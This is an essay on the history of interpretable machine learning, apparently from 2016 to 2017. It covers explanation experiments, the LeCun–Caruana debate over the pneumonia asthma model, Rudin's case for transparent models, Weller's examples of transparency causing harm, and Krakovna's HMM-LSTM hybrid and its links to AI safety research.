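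Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support to their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct an AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time if they saw the reasoning and 30.6% if they saw the short answer. Those who saw the ranked list accepted a wrong first choice in 80.0% of such cases. The experiment also did not test whether the written reasoning described how GPT-4 had reached its answer, so the explanations could have been, in Herman's terms, persuasive without being descriptive.

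*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) suggests that explanations help in some experiments and not in others because only some of them tell people anything they could not work out for themselves. The paper uses decision theory to calculate how well an ideal decision-maker could do with people's own judgements alone, and how much better with the explanations as well. If the difference is small, even an ideal user would gain little from the explanations.

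The paper reanalysed two earlier experiments on this basis. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation improved their performance. In the other, they judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations helped very little. The calculation showed that those explanations could add almost nothing to what people could already tell from the text. The paper recommends that researchers first test people without explanations, find out where they go wrong, and then choose explanations that supply what they are missing.

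## Does machine learning need interpretability, and can it do harm?

Most of the evidence that explanations help people only modestly came after 2017, but some researchers already doubted that machine learning needed interpretability at all. On 7 December 2017, the Long Beach symposium held a debate on roughly the motion that interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Rich Caruana argued for it, relying on the pneumonia case. Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research and a pioneer of deep learning, argued against it, relying on the history of medicine.

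### The debate in Long Beach

The NIPS programme entry, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017), lists only three of the four speakers and gives neither the motion nor the sides. The fourth was probably Kilian Weinberger, a Cornell computer scientist, speaking alongside LeCun, and Simard probably supported Caruana, his colleague at Microsoft. Recordings exist, but the written reactions drew mostly on a summary posted on Twitter, so the written record of LeCun's remarks is second-hand. *My NIPS write up*, a blog post by a data scientist who attended, mentions people's excitement about the "celebrities" on stage. Krakovna found the debate "somewhat sloppy but entertaining".

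LeCun had already argued about understanding that week with Ali Rahimi, a Google researcher who said in an award speech at the conference that machine learning had "become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun replied that this was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding was good, but thought that inventing new methods was another important goal, and that in the history of technology inventions had almost always come before theory. Rahimi was complaining that nobody knew why the training methods worked, rather than that nobody knew what a particular trained model had learned. LeCun answered both complaints in much the same way, by saying that people can build something useful before they understand it.

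In the debate he reportedly argued that testing is what matters in the end. Doctors accept a drug because it has passed its trials, and people took aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked, in about 1970. He also said he would rather have good predictions than good interpretability.

Some doctors would agree. *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017), a blog post from eleven days later, reports that many of David Bau's physician friends regarded rigorous testing as the ultimate proof that something is useful, whatever the theory behind it. Bau disagreed, but their attitude fits Lipton's complaint that researchers kept announcing what doctors would refuse to accept but didn't ask any doctors.

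### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the fullest account of the case. The aim of the 1990s project was for hospitals to admit the patients most likely to die and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

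The asthma rule came from a less accurate program that learned if-then rules from the same data, not from examining the network. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that when the researchers showed the rule to the doctors, the doctors thought it was probably a true pattern. Asthmatics receive aggressive treatment, and they probably also notice trouble with their breathing early and reach care sooner.

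The researchers inferred that the network had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthmatics, but decided not to use it on patients because the rule-learning program might have missed other patterns of the same kind. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

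Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients. Of these patients, 1,542 (10.86%) had died. They trained a generalized additive model with pairwise terms, which has the form

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

If p is the probability of death, the log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). Each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the term for a pair of features, which a person can view as a heat map. Training fits the single-feature curves first, then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. The final model used only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs and had 56 terms in all.

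The baseline β₀ is about −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other terms add up to zero, the total is about −0.85, or a risk of 30%.

The researchers also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These were the AUCs:

| Model | Pneumonia | Readmission |
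|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs was the best of the five on pneumonia and practically equal to boosted trees on readmission. The comparison doesn't include the old neural network, which Caruana and colleagues put about 0.02 above logistic regression on the pneumonia data. The additive model's lead was slightly smaller, at 0.014, although Caruana later described the network and the additive model as equally accurate.

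The new model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but this time the pattern was visible in the graph for asthma. The researchers could delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk. They had shifted every term to average zero over the training patients, so deleting one would not bias the other predictions. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana later named heart disease as another example. The rule-learning program had never found rules about chest pain or heart disease. If the 1990s team had corrected the network for asthma and used it, it might have sent such patients home.

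Caruana warned that deleting the asthma column from the data before training doesn't solve the problem, probably because other features, such as wheezing, carry some of the same information and would take over part of the effect, where nobody would think to look for it. He recommended keeping features like asthma in the data so that their effects show up in one place, and then editing the model. He gave the same advice for race and gender.

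The model's graphs don't show why a pattern exists, so reading them was only part of the work. Caruana and colleagues noticed that the risk jumped at ages 67 and 86, and could only guess whether the causes were retirement, different treatment of the very old, or chance. Whether a pattern is a fault also depends on what the model is used for. An insurer who wants to forecast costs should keep the asthma effect, since asthmatics do die less often under current care. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so the researchers examined the six largest for each of three patients.

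### Could testing have found the fault?

Caruana's argument for interpretability has four steps:

1. A model can predict well on records held back for testing and still be dangerous to act on.
2. Better tests will reveal the danger only if the testers know what to look for.
3. People find out what to look for by reading the model.
4. Hospitals should therefore not use a model that nobody can read.

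LeCun seems to have accepted that a model can pass a test and still be dangerous. When Caruana raised the asthma case, LeCun reportedly conceded only that one has to be careful in testing. He could hardly have denied that a dangerous model can pass, because test records from the same hospitals contain the same flaw as the training records. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die under intensive care and 20% would die at home (the numbers are invented). The records show only the 5%. If the penalty is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), a model that predicts 5% for asthmatics has an average penalty of 0.0475. A model that predicts 20%, the figure the hospital needs, averages 0.07. The dangerous model therefore scores better on the test, and adding more records of this kind would only make the result look more certain.

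But LeCun's comparison was with drug trials, and a trial is a much better test. Researchers would let the model decide for one random group of patients and doctors decide for another, then count the deaths. The count would include asthmatics' deaths even if the researchers knew nothing about asthma. This is the best reply to Caruana, and it shows that testers don't always have to know what to look for.

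The researchers might still miss the problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 50 of them asthmatic, and the model sends every asthmatic home. About ten asthmatics would die in the model's group and two or three in the other. About 109 of every 1,000 such patients normally die, and that total often varies by ten by chance, so seven or eight extra deaths wouldn't stand out. The total might even fall, since Caruana and colleagues point out that low-risk patients are safer outside hospital. The researchers could compare the groups separately for each of the 46 features, but at the usual 5% threshold about two of those comparisons would look significant by chance. Someone who had seen the asthma graph would know to plan a comparison of asthmatics in advance.

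The claim that people find such faults by reading the model is also open to dispute, since the 1990s team found this one by reading a different model. A hospital could train a transparent model to look for problems in its data, correct them, and then use a black box. In the slides for an August talk, Caruana (2017) responded by asking what other "bad patterns" the rule-learning program had missed. It's a good question, but it applies to transparent models too. A doctor who sees a curve must still recognise it as wrong, and in the apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues, people who saw a model's weights were less likely to correct its worst mistakes.

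I think the real disagreement is over the last step, which depends on how one weighs a measured benefit against a risk of unknown size. The 1990s team gave up some accuracy by rejecting the network, and doctors who rely on a less accurate model will also send home some patients who should stay. If doctors had waited for an explanation of how aspirin works, patients would have gone without it for decades. But the 1990s team was deciding whether to start a trial at all, and it already had evidence that the network had learned at least one dangerous pattern.

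The statistician Dan Simpson, who had read only the Twitter summary, objected strongly to LeCun's comparison. He took LeCun to mean that researchers try a drug and hope not too many people die, which ignores the careful design of trials and their stopping rules. This was partly unfair. Someone who had since learned what LeCun said replied that LeCun had described trials as going in stages, starting with animals, and stopping early if too many patients die or the drug is clearly working. But Simpson also argued that predictive AI had shown little of the design or ethics of drug trials. This objection is stronger if one thinks highly of those trials, since few developers in 2017 tested a model by randomly assigning people to it.

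Simpson also thought the answer depended on what it takes to get more data. Where collecting new data would harm people or science, he wanted to be able to interpret a model to check that its predictions made sense. For a problem like the board game Go, where a program can generate unlimited data without such harm, he saw no need for interpretability. He also complained that all four debaters were men.

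Bau made a more general case against relying on tests. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations of them, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no test can cover a significant share. But a random sample is enough to estimate the average failure rate. If 3,000 random cases produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand, however many combinations are possible. Bau's stronger argument was that a sample is a reliable guide to the future only if the world stays the same, and people keep changing it, sometimes to defeat the system. He compared interpretable rules to law and engineering standards, which people developed to handle new situations. He added that he would probably write his dissertation on how to find such rules in deep networks.

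### Rudin's case for transparent models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or a defendant's number of previous arrests. On such data, she wrote, complex and simple methods often perform about equally well.

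She drew on her work on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, with records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and in their assumptions, and training again. The most accurate models they found were small ones with meaningful features. Machine learning researchers usually compare methods by testing finished models on a fixed dataset, which doesn't measure the gains from correcting data and assumptions.

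Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on data from Broward County in Florida, produced a model that fits in a few lines. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
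- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
- the person has more than three previous offences

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its rates of true and false positives were similar to those of COMPAS. CORELS finds the rule list that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but it took less than a minute for these data.

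Long questionnaires are also prone to mistakes. Rudin noted that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. With 130 independent entries, about 73% of surveys would. A judge who can't see the formula may not realise that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and so may fail to take that into account.

COMPAS is an awkward example for the debate about neural networks, though. Rudin acknowledged that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if the company published it. Her comparison is a good argument against paying for a secret formula, but it provides little evidence about deep learning.

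Rudin also objected to post hoc explanations. She argued that an explanation can't match a black box perfectly, because if it did, one could use the explanation instead of the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell when. It may also agree for the wrong reasons. Journalists at ProPublica had fitted a linear model that included race to the COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thought COMPAS might depend on race only through race's correlations with age and criminal history.

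This argument works against explanations that are substitute models, but some explanations describe only part of a model's behavior. "You would have got the loan if you had $1,000 less debt" can be exactly true of a black box without describing the rest of it. Rudin considered such counterfactual explanations inadequate for serious decisions, partly because they don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts the model lacks. This objection is about usefulness, and the explanations can still be faithful to the model.

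Rudin also answered several defences of black boxes. Some people said that black boxes find hidden patterns, but she replied that a transparent model might find the same ones if its designers were skilled enough. She agreed that transparent models take more work and expertise, but thought this effort small compared with the harm of a flawed decision about someone's liberty or health. Others feared that applicants would game a published model. Rudin thought this mostly showed that the model was badly designed, since raising one's credit score ought to mean becoming more creditworthy. Lipton's example of the debt ratio suggests that such a model is hard to design.

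Rudin thought profit was the one obstacle to interpretable models that only policy could remove. A company can't charge for each use of a three-rule model that anyone can copy. She suggested banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker policy would require companies to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) attributes the problem partly to the field's history. Machine learning developed on low-stakes tasks such as reading handwriting and placing advertisements, and most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model.

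The Long Beach symposium's notice, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, announced an explainability competition. The contest, held in 2018, asked entrants to build a complicated black box and explain how it worked. One team ignored the instructions and submitted a fully interpretable model, according to We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*.

Rudin's proposed ban would leave LeCun's position largely unaffected, because it applies only where a transparent model is just as accurate, and he was asking what to do when the black box is better. Rudin wrote that she had never met a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience was mainly with tables of data. For images, she claimed only that designers could build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. Language is harder still. Ribeiro and his colleagues had argued in New York that no short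 set of rules could judge the sentiment of English sentences, and no transparent model comes close to doing what large language models now do.

### When transparency does harm

The debaters disagreed about whether interpretability was necessary, but *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017), a paper at the Sydney workshop, had already questioned whether it was always good. Weller argued that its value depends on who receives the information and what they do with it. An explanation that suits one person may be useless to another. A developer needs to find faults, a user wants to know how the system will behave in new circumstances, and someone refused a loan wants to check and perhaps challenge that one decision. After a self-driving car crashes, an investigator needs a detailed record of every step.

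In these cases the person who receives the explanation usually benefits from it, provided it is faithful. Weller distinguished this audience from the beneficiary because the two can differ. An online shop may explain a recommendation to get the customer to buy the product, or a company may offer reasons that make users comfortable enough to stay. Even if it gives only true reasons, the company can choose the ones that suit it from among many.

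Weller illustrated the danger with a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library photocopier. When they gave no reason, 60% of people let them in, compared with 94% when they said they were in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which told people nothing new. A company might likewise satisfy its users with an empty explanation. The favour was small, so the result doesn't show that empty reasons would satisfy someone denied parole, but it supports Herman's worry about explanations that merely persuade.

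Publishing all of a system's code and data has other drawbacks. Bulgaria had passed a law requiring much government software to be open source, and Weller considered what would happen if a system like COMPAS had to be fully released. People could game it, private companies would have less incentive to develop something better, and the data might expose the people it described. Rudin proposed addressing the weaker incentive by paying developers a lump sum and giving the model to the public.

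On safety, Weller came close to LeCun's view. Like the symposium's organisers, he thought that understanding how a self-driving car works could help make it reliable, but he warned against treating transparency as the goal. Engineers might spend years trying to understand the car completely when the same effort could have improved safety directly. He thought it might make sense to use a car without full transparency if it passed tests like those for aircraft autopilots and accidents were extremely rare. He asked whether people would prefer full transparency with many deaths a year or much less transparency with far fewer deaths. This comparison relies on tests to establish that deaths will be rare, and Caruana doubted that they could.

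Weller also described a simulation by Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod in which agents could see which of four tribes other agents belonged to. Each could cooperate or not with its own tribe and with outsiders. After many rounds of evolution, almost all of them cooperated only within their tribe, so making tribe membership visible had led to discrimination. Caruana's advice to keep race in the data, which seems to conflict with this result, was meant to let designers see the effect of race so that they could remove it. The agents in the simulation instead used what they saw to decide whom to help.

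### How more information can slow everyone down

Weller's clearest example of harm involves no deception or prejudice. It is a version of Braess's paradox, a result about road networks from 1968. Six drivers travel from s to t, and each chooses the fastest route. They can go through u or through v, and every road slows down as more cars use it. If x is the number of cars on a road, the delays are:

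| Road | Delay |
|---|---|
| s to u | 10x |
| u to t | x + 50 |
| s to v | x + 50 |
| v to t | 10x |

Three drivers take each route, and each has a delay of 10 × 3 + 3 + 50 = 83. Nobody can do better by switching.

Now suppose that there has always been a road from u to v, with a delay of x + 10, and that everyone learns about it. A driver who used to go through u can turn off there and take the road to v. The delay on this route is 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, so the switch saves 2. But there are now four cars on the road from v to t, so the delay rises to 93 for the three drivers who go straight from s to v. One of them can reduce it to 92 by becoming the fourth driver to go from s to u and then taking the road to v.

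Two drivers now use each of the three routes, and all six have a delay of 92:

- through u only: 40 + 52
- through v only: 52 + 40
- through u and then v: 40 + 12 + 40

Again, nobody can gain by switching alone. Everyone is worse off than before, although the information was true and every driver used it sensibly. Each driver ignores the delay they cause to others, which economists call an externality.

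The same thing can happen when drivers know the road exists but are unsure of its condition. Suppose roadworks add 30 to its delay half the time. Drivers who don't know whether there are roadworks expect the road to take 10 + 15 = 25 when empty, which would make the new route 30 + 25 + 30 = 85, so they stay on the old routes, with a delay of 83. If an app tells everyone about the roadworks each morning, they avoid the road on bad days, with a delay of 83, and use it on good days, with a delay of 92. The average delay rises from 83 to 87.5.

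The example shows that such harm is possible, but not that it is common. Explaining a medical diagnosis has no obvious equivalent of a traffic jam. Explaining a lending model might, if thousands of applicants learned the same trick and the lender responded by tightening its rules for everyone. A road authority that understood the network could also prevent the harm without secrecy, by publishing the map and charging a toll on the road from u to v. If drivers considered the toll as bad as 15 units of delay, the route using the new road would be equivalent to a delay of 30 + 10 + 15 + 30 = 85 even when that road was empty, so they would keep to the old routes and their delay of 83.

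## Who came out of concern for AI safety, and what did they present?

Weller was one of the few people at the four meetings with ties to researchers who worried about advanced AI. His Sydney paper lists among his affiliations the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre led from Cambridge that studies both the present and long-term effects of AI. But when he discusses safety, his example is a self-driving car. It is hard to tell from this whether the dangers of advanced AI influenced his interest in transparency, and the same is true of almost everyone else who might have come for that reason.

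### A rule for counting

In the count below, a researcher is safety-motivated if they had written, by the end of 2017, that the risks of advanced AI were among their reasons for the work. Wanting to make medical models or self-driving cars safe isn't enough, since most people at these meetings wanted that.

A paper didn't necessarily come out of concern for AI safety just because it studied a technique that safety researchers like. One of the Barcelona papers was about inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. People worried about advanced AI hoped to use it to teach machines what humans want, but the paper's abstract on Nuit Blanche is about handling large decision problems efficiently, with a robot navigating a complex environment as the example.

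The people who may have come out of concern for AI safety are those who appear in the programmes of the four meetings and had some link to a safety organisation, a safety workshop or published work on safety.

| Person | Part in the four meetings | Link to safety | Safety-motivated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viktoriya Krakovna | Papers in New York and Barcelona, talk in Long Beach | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute; named the risks of more powerful systems in her thesis | Yes |
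| Adrian Weller | Co-organiser, author and panel moderator in Sydney | Leverhulme Centre; co-organised three workshops on reliable machine learning | Possibly |
| Percy Liang | Invited speaker in New York | Co-organised two of the same workshops | Possibly |
| Zachary Lipton | Papers in New York and Long Beach, panellist in Long Beach | Co-wrote a paper on agents that repeat catastrophic mistakes | No stated reason |
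| Finale Doshi-Velez | Krakovna's co-author, invited speaker in Barcelona | Spoke at a workshop on safety-critical uses | No stated reason |
| Kush Varshney | Co-organiser in New York and Sydney | Wrote about safety as an engineering problem | No |

Krakovna is the only person who clearly came out of concern for AI safety. None of the nine organisers clearly did, although Weller may have. Krakovna co-wrote two of the meetings' 89 papers, and both present versions of the same method. At least 26 of the 31 Barcelona abstracts and all nine Sydney abstracts do not mention advanced AI.

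These figures are minimums, because an author with no public link to safety could have had the same worries and not mentioned them in a four-page technical paper. Krakovna did not mention hers in her workshop papers, and she would have failed the test if it had considered only those papers.

### Joining a neural network to a simpler model

Krakovna was finishing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard when she and Doshi-Velez, one of her supervisors, presented *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models* (Krakovna and Doshi-Velez, 2016) in New York. They presented a revised version with the same title in Barcelona six months later. In both versions, they try to make a black box partly transparent by giving some of its work to a model people can read.

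Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to predict the next character of a text. Ribeiro and colleagues had tried to explain the same type of network with LIME. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a list of numbers from each step to the next. The list has to contain whatever the network needs for its next prediction, but the individual numbers may not mean anything to a person.

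A hidden Markov model, or HMM, carries information forward in a simpler form. It assumes that at every step the text is in one of a few hidden states, for example ten. One table gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and another gives the probability of each character in each state. The model predicts the next character y with

P(y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ Tᵢⱼ Eⱼ(y)

where pᵢ is the probability that the text is now in state i, Tᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and Eⱼ(y) is the probability that state j produces y. Suppose that there are two states, one producing only letters and the other only spaces (the example is invented). The model is 90% sure that it is in the letter state. The letter state leads to the space state 20% of the time, and one space never follows another. The probability of a space is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0, or 18%.

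The hybrid combines the two models in the last layer. An LSTM normally scores each possible next character with a weighted sum of its own numbers. The hybrid adds the HMM's state probabilities to that sum:

scores = W h + V p + b

Here h is the LSTM's list of numbers, p is the list of HMM state probabilities, W and V are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. In the main version, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained the HMM first and then the LSTM. The LSTM only had to fill the gaps in the HMM's predictions, so it could be smaller, with fewer numbers for a person to interpret. In another version they trained both parts together, which took about ten times as long.

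In the New York paper, the researchers also tried the reverse, a post hoc explanation in which they trained an ordinary LSTM and then fitted an HMM to its internal state. On Shakespeare's plays, this method predicted the next character worse than a ten-state HMM trained directly on the text. The Barcelona version leaves out this experiment.

### How well the hybrid worked

The main tests used a million characters of Shakespeare and five million characters of source code from the Linux operating system. The scores below are average log probabilities of the correct next character, so scores closer to zero are better. A score of −2.41 means the model typically gave the right character a probability of about 9%, and −2.30 means about 10%. The HMM in these hybrids had ten states and, on its own, scored −2.76 on Linux and −2.69 on Shakespeare.

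| Text | Numbers in the LSTM's list | LSTM alone | HMM first, then LSTM | Both trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 5 | −2.54 | −2.33 | −2.37 |
| Linux | 10 | −2.17 | −2.14 | −2.19 |
| Linux | 20 | −1.88 | −1.87 | −1.91 |
| Shakespeare | 5 | −2.41 | −2.30 | −2.21 |
| Shakespeare | 10 | −2.23 | −2.19 | −2.12 |
| Shakespeare | 20 | −2.03 | −2.05 | −1.97 |

The HMM helped the smallest LSTMs most. With 20 numbers, training the HMM first made almost no difference on Linux and slightly hurt performance on Shakespeare. Training the HMM and LSTM together was better on Shakespeare, the smaller dataset, but worse on Linux.

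Comparing models with LSTMs of the same size also favours the hybrid, because its HMM adds parameters. On Shakespeare, a plain LSTM with a state of ten numbers had 2,130 parameters and scored −2.23. That was slightly better than the −2.26 scored by a hybrid with 2,165 parameters, which combined a five-number LSTM with a 20-state HMM trained first. A jointly trained hybrid beat both, scoring −2.21 with 1,515 parameters.

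To see what the models had learned, Krakovna and Doshi-Velez coloured each character of the text by the HMM's state, and separately by clusters of the LSTM's internal values. On the Linux code, the HMM separated the spaces in comments and indentation from other spaces, and one of its states picked out punctuation and brackets. The LSTM distinguished opening brackets from closing ones. On Shakespeare, the HMM had found punctuation and some of the vowels, and the LSTM largely did not duplicate this.

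They also trained decision trees to predict individual numbers in the LSTM's list from the preceding characters. Most of the ten numbers tracked the symbols that mark comments. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez took this as a sign that the network spreads such features over several numbers. That complicates the aim of using a smaller LSTM, which was to let a person interpret its numbers one by one. The papers report no test of whether the hybrid helped anyone understand the network or find a mistake in it.

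The Barcelona version added medical data, where the task was to detect heartbeats from six signals, such as an electrocardiogram. On this data, the HMM alone did almost as well as the hybrid and was much easier to read. For a single patient, the best hybrid scored −0.33 and the HMM −0.34. With 15 patients for training and five for testing, the HMM, the LSTM and the hybrid all scored −0.54 on the original signals.

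### Safety in the thesis but not in the papers

Neither version of the paper mentions long-term safety or uses the word "safety". Both begin with health care, where practitioners were reluctant to let an opaque system make important decisions. They then note that image classifiers could be very confident and wrong about images designed to fool them, and that Google Photos had labelled black people as gorillas in 2015. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez expected recurrent networks to fail in similar ways, and wanted to trace such errors to the features that caused them.

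Krakovna gave a further reason in her doctoral thesis, *Building Interpretable Models* (Krakovna, 2016), whose last chapter presents the same research. She wrote in the two-page introduction that as machine learning methods become "more autonomous and powerful", avoiding accidents and unintended consequences will be a crucial and difficult challenge. She argued that this made it even more important to understand the models' weaknesses and trace the causes of poor predictions, and she cited a 2016 paper on AI accidents whose first author was Dario Amodei. She also gave more ordinary reasons, including medicine, debugging and the EU's supposed right to explanation. In the acknowledgements, she thanked her co-founders at the Future of Life Institute.

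The thesis is dated September 2016, between the two workshops. Krakovna had therefore made the connection in writing before the Barcelona meeting, but the paper she took there left it out. She may have thought that the audience would not welcome it, or that a short paper about a method didn't need it. Nobody at the 2016 meetings could have learned from the papers that one of their authors was worried about advanced AI.

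### Weller, Liang and the question of money

The evidence about Weller and Liang comes mainly from another series of workshops, Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. Both helped organise the 2016 workshops in New York and Barcelona, and Weller also helped organise the 2017 one in Sydney. The notice that ICML printed for the New York workshop included the aim of "ensuring AI systems are robust and beneficial in the long run". This sounds like long-term safety, but it could also mean that a system should keep working as conditions change. Six people organised the New York workshop, so its notice is poor evidence of what any one of them thought.

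The Future of Life Institute may have funded some of their research, including Weller's Sydney paper and Koh and Liang's paper on influence functions, but neither link is confirmed. Even a confirmed grant would be better evidence of the institute's priorities than of the researchers' motives. Koh and Liang presented influence functions as a tool for developing, understanding and diagnosing machine learning models, which would be useful to engineers whether or not they were concerned about AI safety.

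### Varshney's engineering account of safety

Varshney helped to organise both editions of WHI and also wrote about safety, but he came from a different tradition, so his involvement does not show that the workshop began as a safety project. In *On the safety of machine learning*, a 2016 paper that Doshi-Velez and Kim cite, he and Homa Alemzadeh argued that society should think about the safety of machine learning as it does about the safety of power plants and highways. They defined safety in terms of the harm from unwanted outcomes, the risk of those outcomes, and the uncertainty that remains when engineers do not know the risk.

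Engineers have standard ways to reduce such harm, and Varshney and Alemzadeh looked for equivalents in machine learning. One engineering method is inherently safe design, which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. For example, a chemical plant might replace a poisonous substance with a harmless one. An interpretable model is a rough equivalent, because people can find a dangerous pattern, such as the asthma rule, and remove it before anyone uses the model.

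This account could in principle cover advanced AI, but it dealt with machines such as cars and robots, decisions such as loan approvals and prison sentences, and everyday data products. It did not depend on worries about long-term safety. The day after the New York workshop, Varshney helped run another on using machine learning for humanitarian and other social purposes, which fits the same interest in present-day effects.

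### The workshop across town

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild was a more obvious place to discuss long-term safety. Two of its organisers in New York, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on keeping highly capable AI systems from harming humanity. The others were Weller, Liang, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University. Their central question was how to be confident that a system that has worked well so far will keep doing so when its inputs are new or hostile.

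According to ICML's tentative schedule, this workshop and WHI both took place on 23 June 2016. WHI met in Microsoft's offices and the reliability workshop in a Marriott hotel, so anyone interested in both had to choose one or walk between them. Liang was an invited speaker at WHI and helped to organise both the reliability workshop and an optimisation workshop in a third building that day. Since he had a part in three of the day's twelve workshops, his presence at WHI hardly needs a special explanation.

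Workshops on the two subjects were again held at the same time, in Barcelona on 9 December. Nobody from MIRI helped organise the safety workshop this time. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud had joined Steinhardt, Weller and Liang. In the NIPS workshop book, the organisers asked how to deploy autonomous systems "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". One of the workshop's four themes was monitoring, which they described as letting humans meaningfully track the state of a system. That is close to interpretability, so people who came for this theme might have learned something from the other workshop.

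The interpretability and reliability workshops overlapped, so anyone moving between them would have missed a good deal. Doshi-Velez began her talk on evaluating interpretability at 9:30, when the reliability workshop had a talk on scoring how ready a machine learning system is for use. Caruana's talk on health care coincided with one on causal inference. At 4:00, when the interpretability posters went up, the reliability workshop turned to collision avoidance for aircraft.

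The clash was probably a coincidence. Each conference spread its workshops over two days, so any two workshops had roughly an even chance of falling on the same day. At those odds, two or more clashes in three conferences would happen about half the time. The two workshops did not clash in Sydney, where WHI met on 10 August 2017 and the reliability workshop on 11 August, according to the ICML programme.

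### Amodei at the safety-critical workshop

NIPS 2017 also hosted a separate workshop, *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*, in Long Beach on 8 December, the day after the symposium. Its call for papers (Tosi, Vellido and Álvarez, 2017) emphasised health care, robots that work near people, and legal liability, but the suggested topics included "Reinforcement learning and safety in AI" and preventing unintended and harmful behaviour.

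The speakers and panellists included Doshi-Velez, Weller and Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI. Krakovna had cited his work on accidents in her thesis. Amodei went on to lead Anthropic, which now has its own interpretability team. NeurIPS's listing for Amodei (2017) confirms that he gave an invited talk but has no title or abstract, so it doesn't show whether he discussed advanced AI or hospital software.

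The workshop's organisers did not assume that understanding a model would make it safe. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who had been on the symposium's panel the day before, gave a talk called *Is interpretability and explainability enough for safe and reliable decision making?* (Saria, 2017).

The invitation to Amodei, who was known for work on AI accidents, shows that people working on medical models and people working on long-term safety could share a programme by the end of 2017. Unexpectedly, it came from three researchers whose call was mostly about medicine and robots, rather than from safety researchers proposing a workshop to get a hearing.

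### Krakovna's view of the two conferences

Krakovna's reports on NIPS for people interested in AI safety are the best contemporary evidence of how one safety researcher saw these meetings. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), she was happy to find a lot of safety-related material at a conference of almost 6,000 people. She listed the Barcelona interpretability workshop under near-term safety, along with a symposium on machine learning and the law. She wrote that the reliability workshop "also covered long-term problems".

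She then described six papers from the conference that were relevant to long-term safety. Three came from the reliability workshop, two from the main conference and one from a workshop on deep reinforcement learning. None came from the interpretability workshop, and she left out her own paper. This would have been the natural place to mention the interpretability workshop if she had seen it as a way to bring long-term safety into NIPS.

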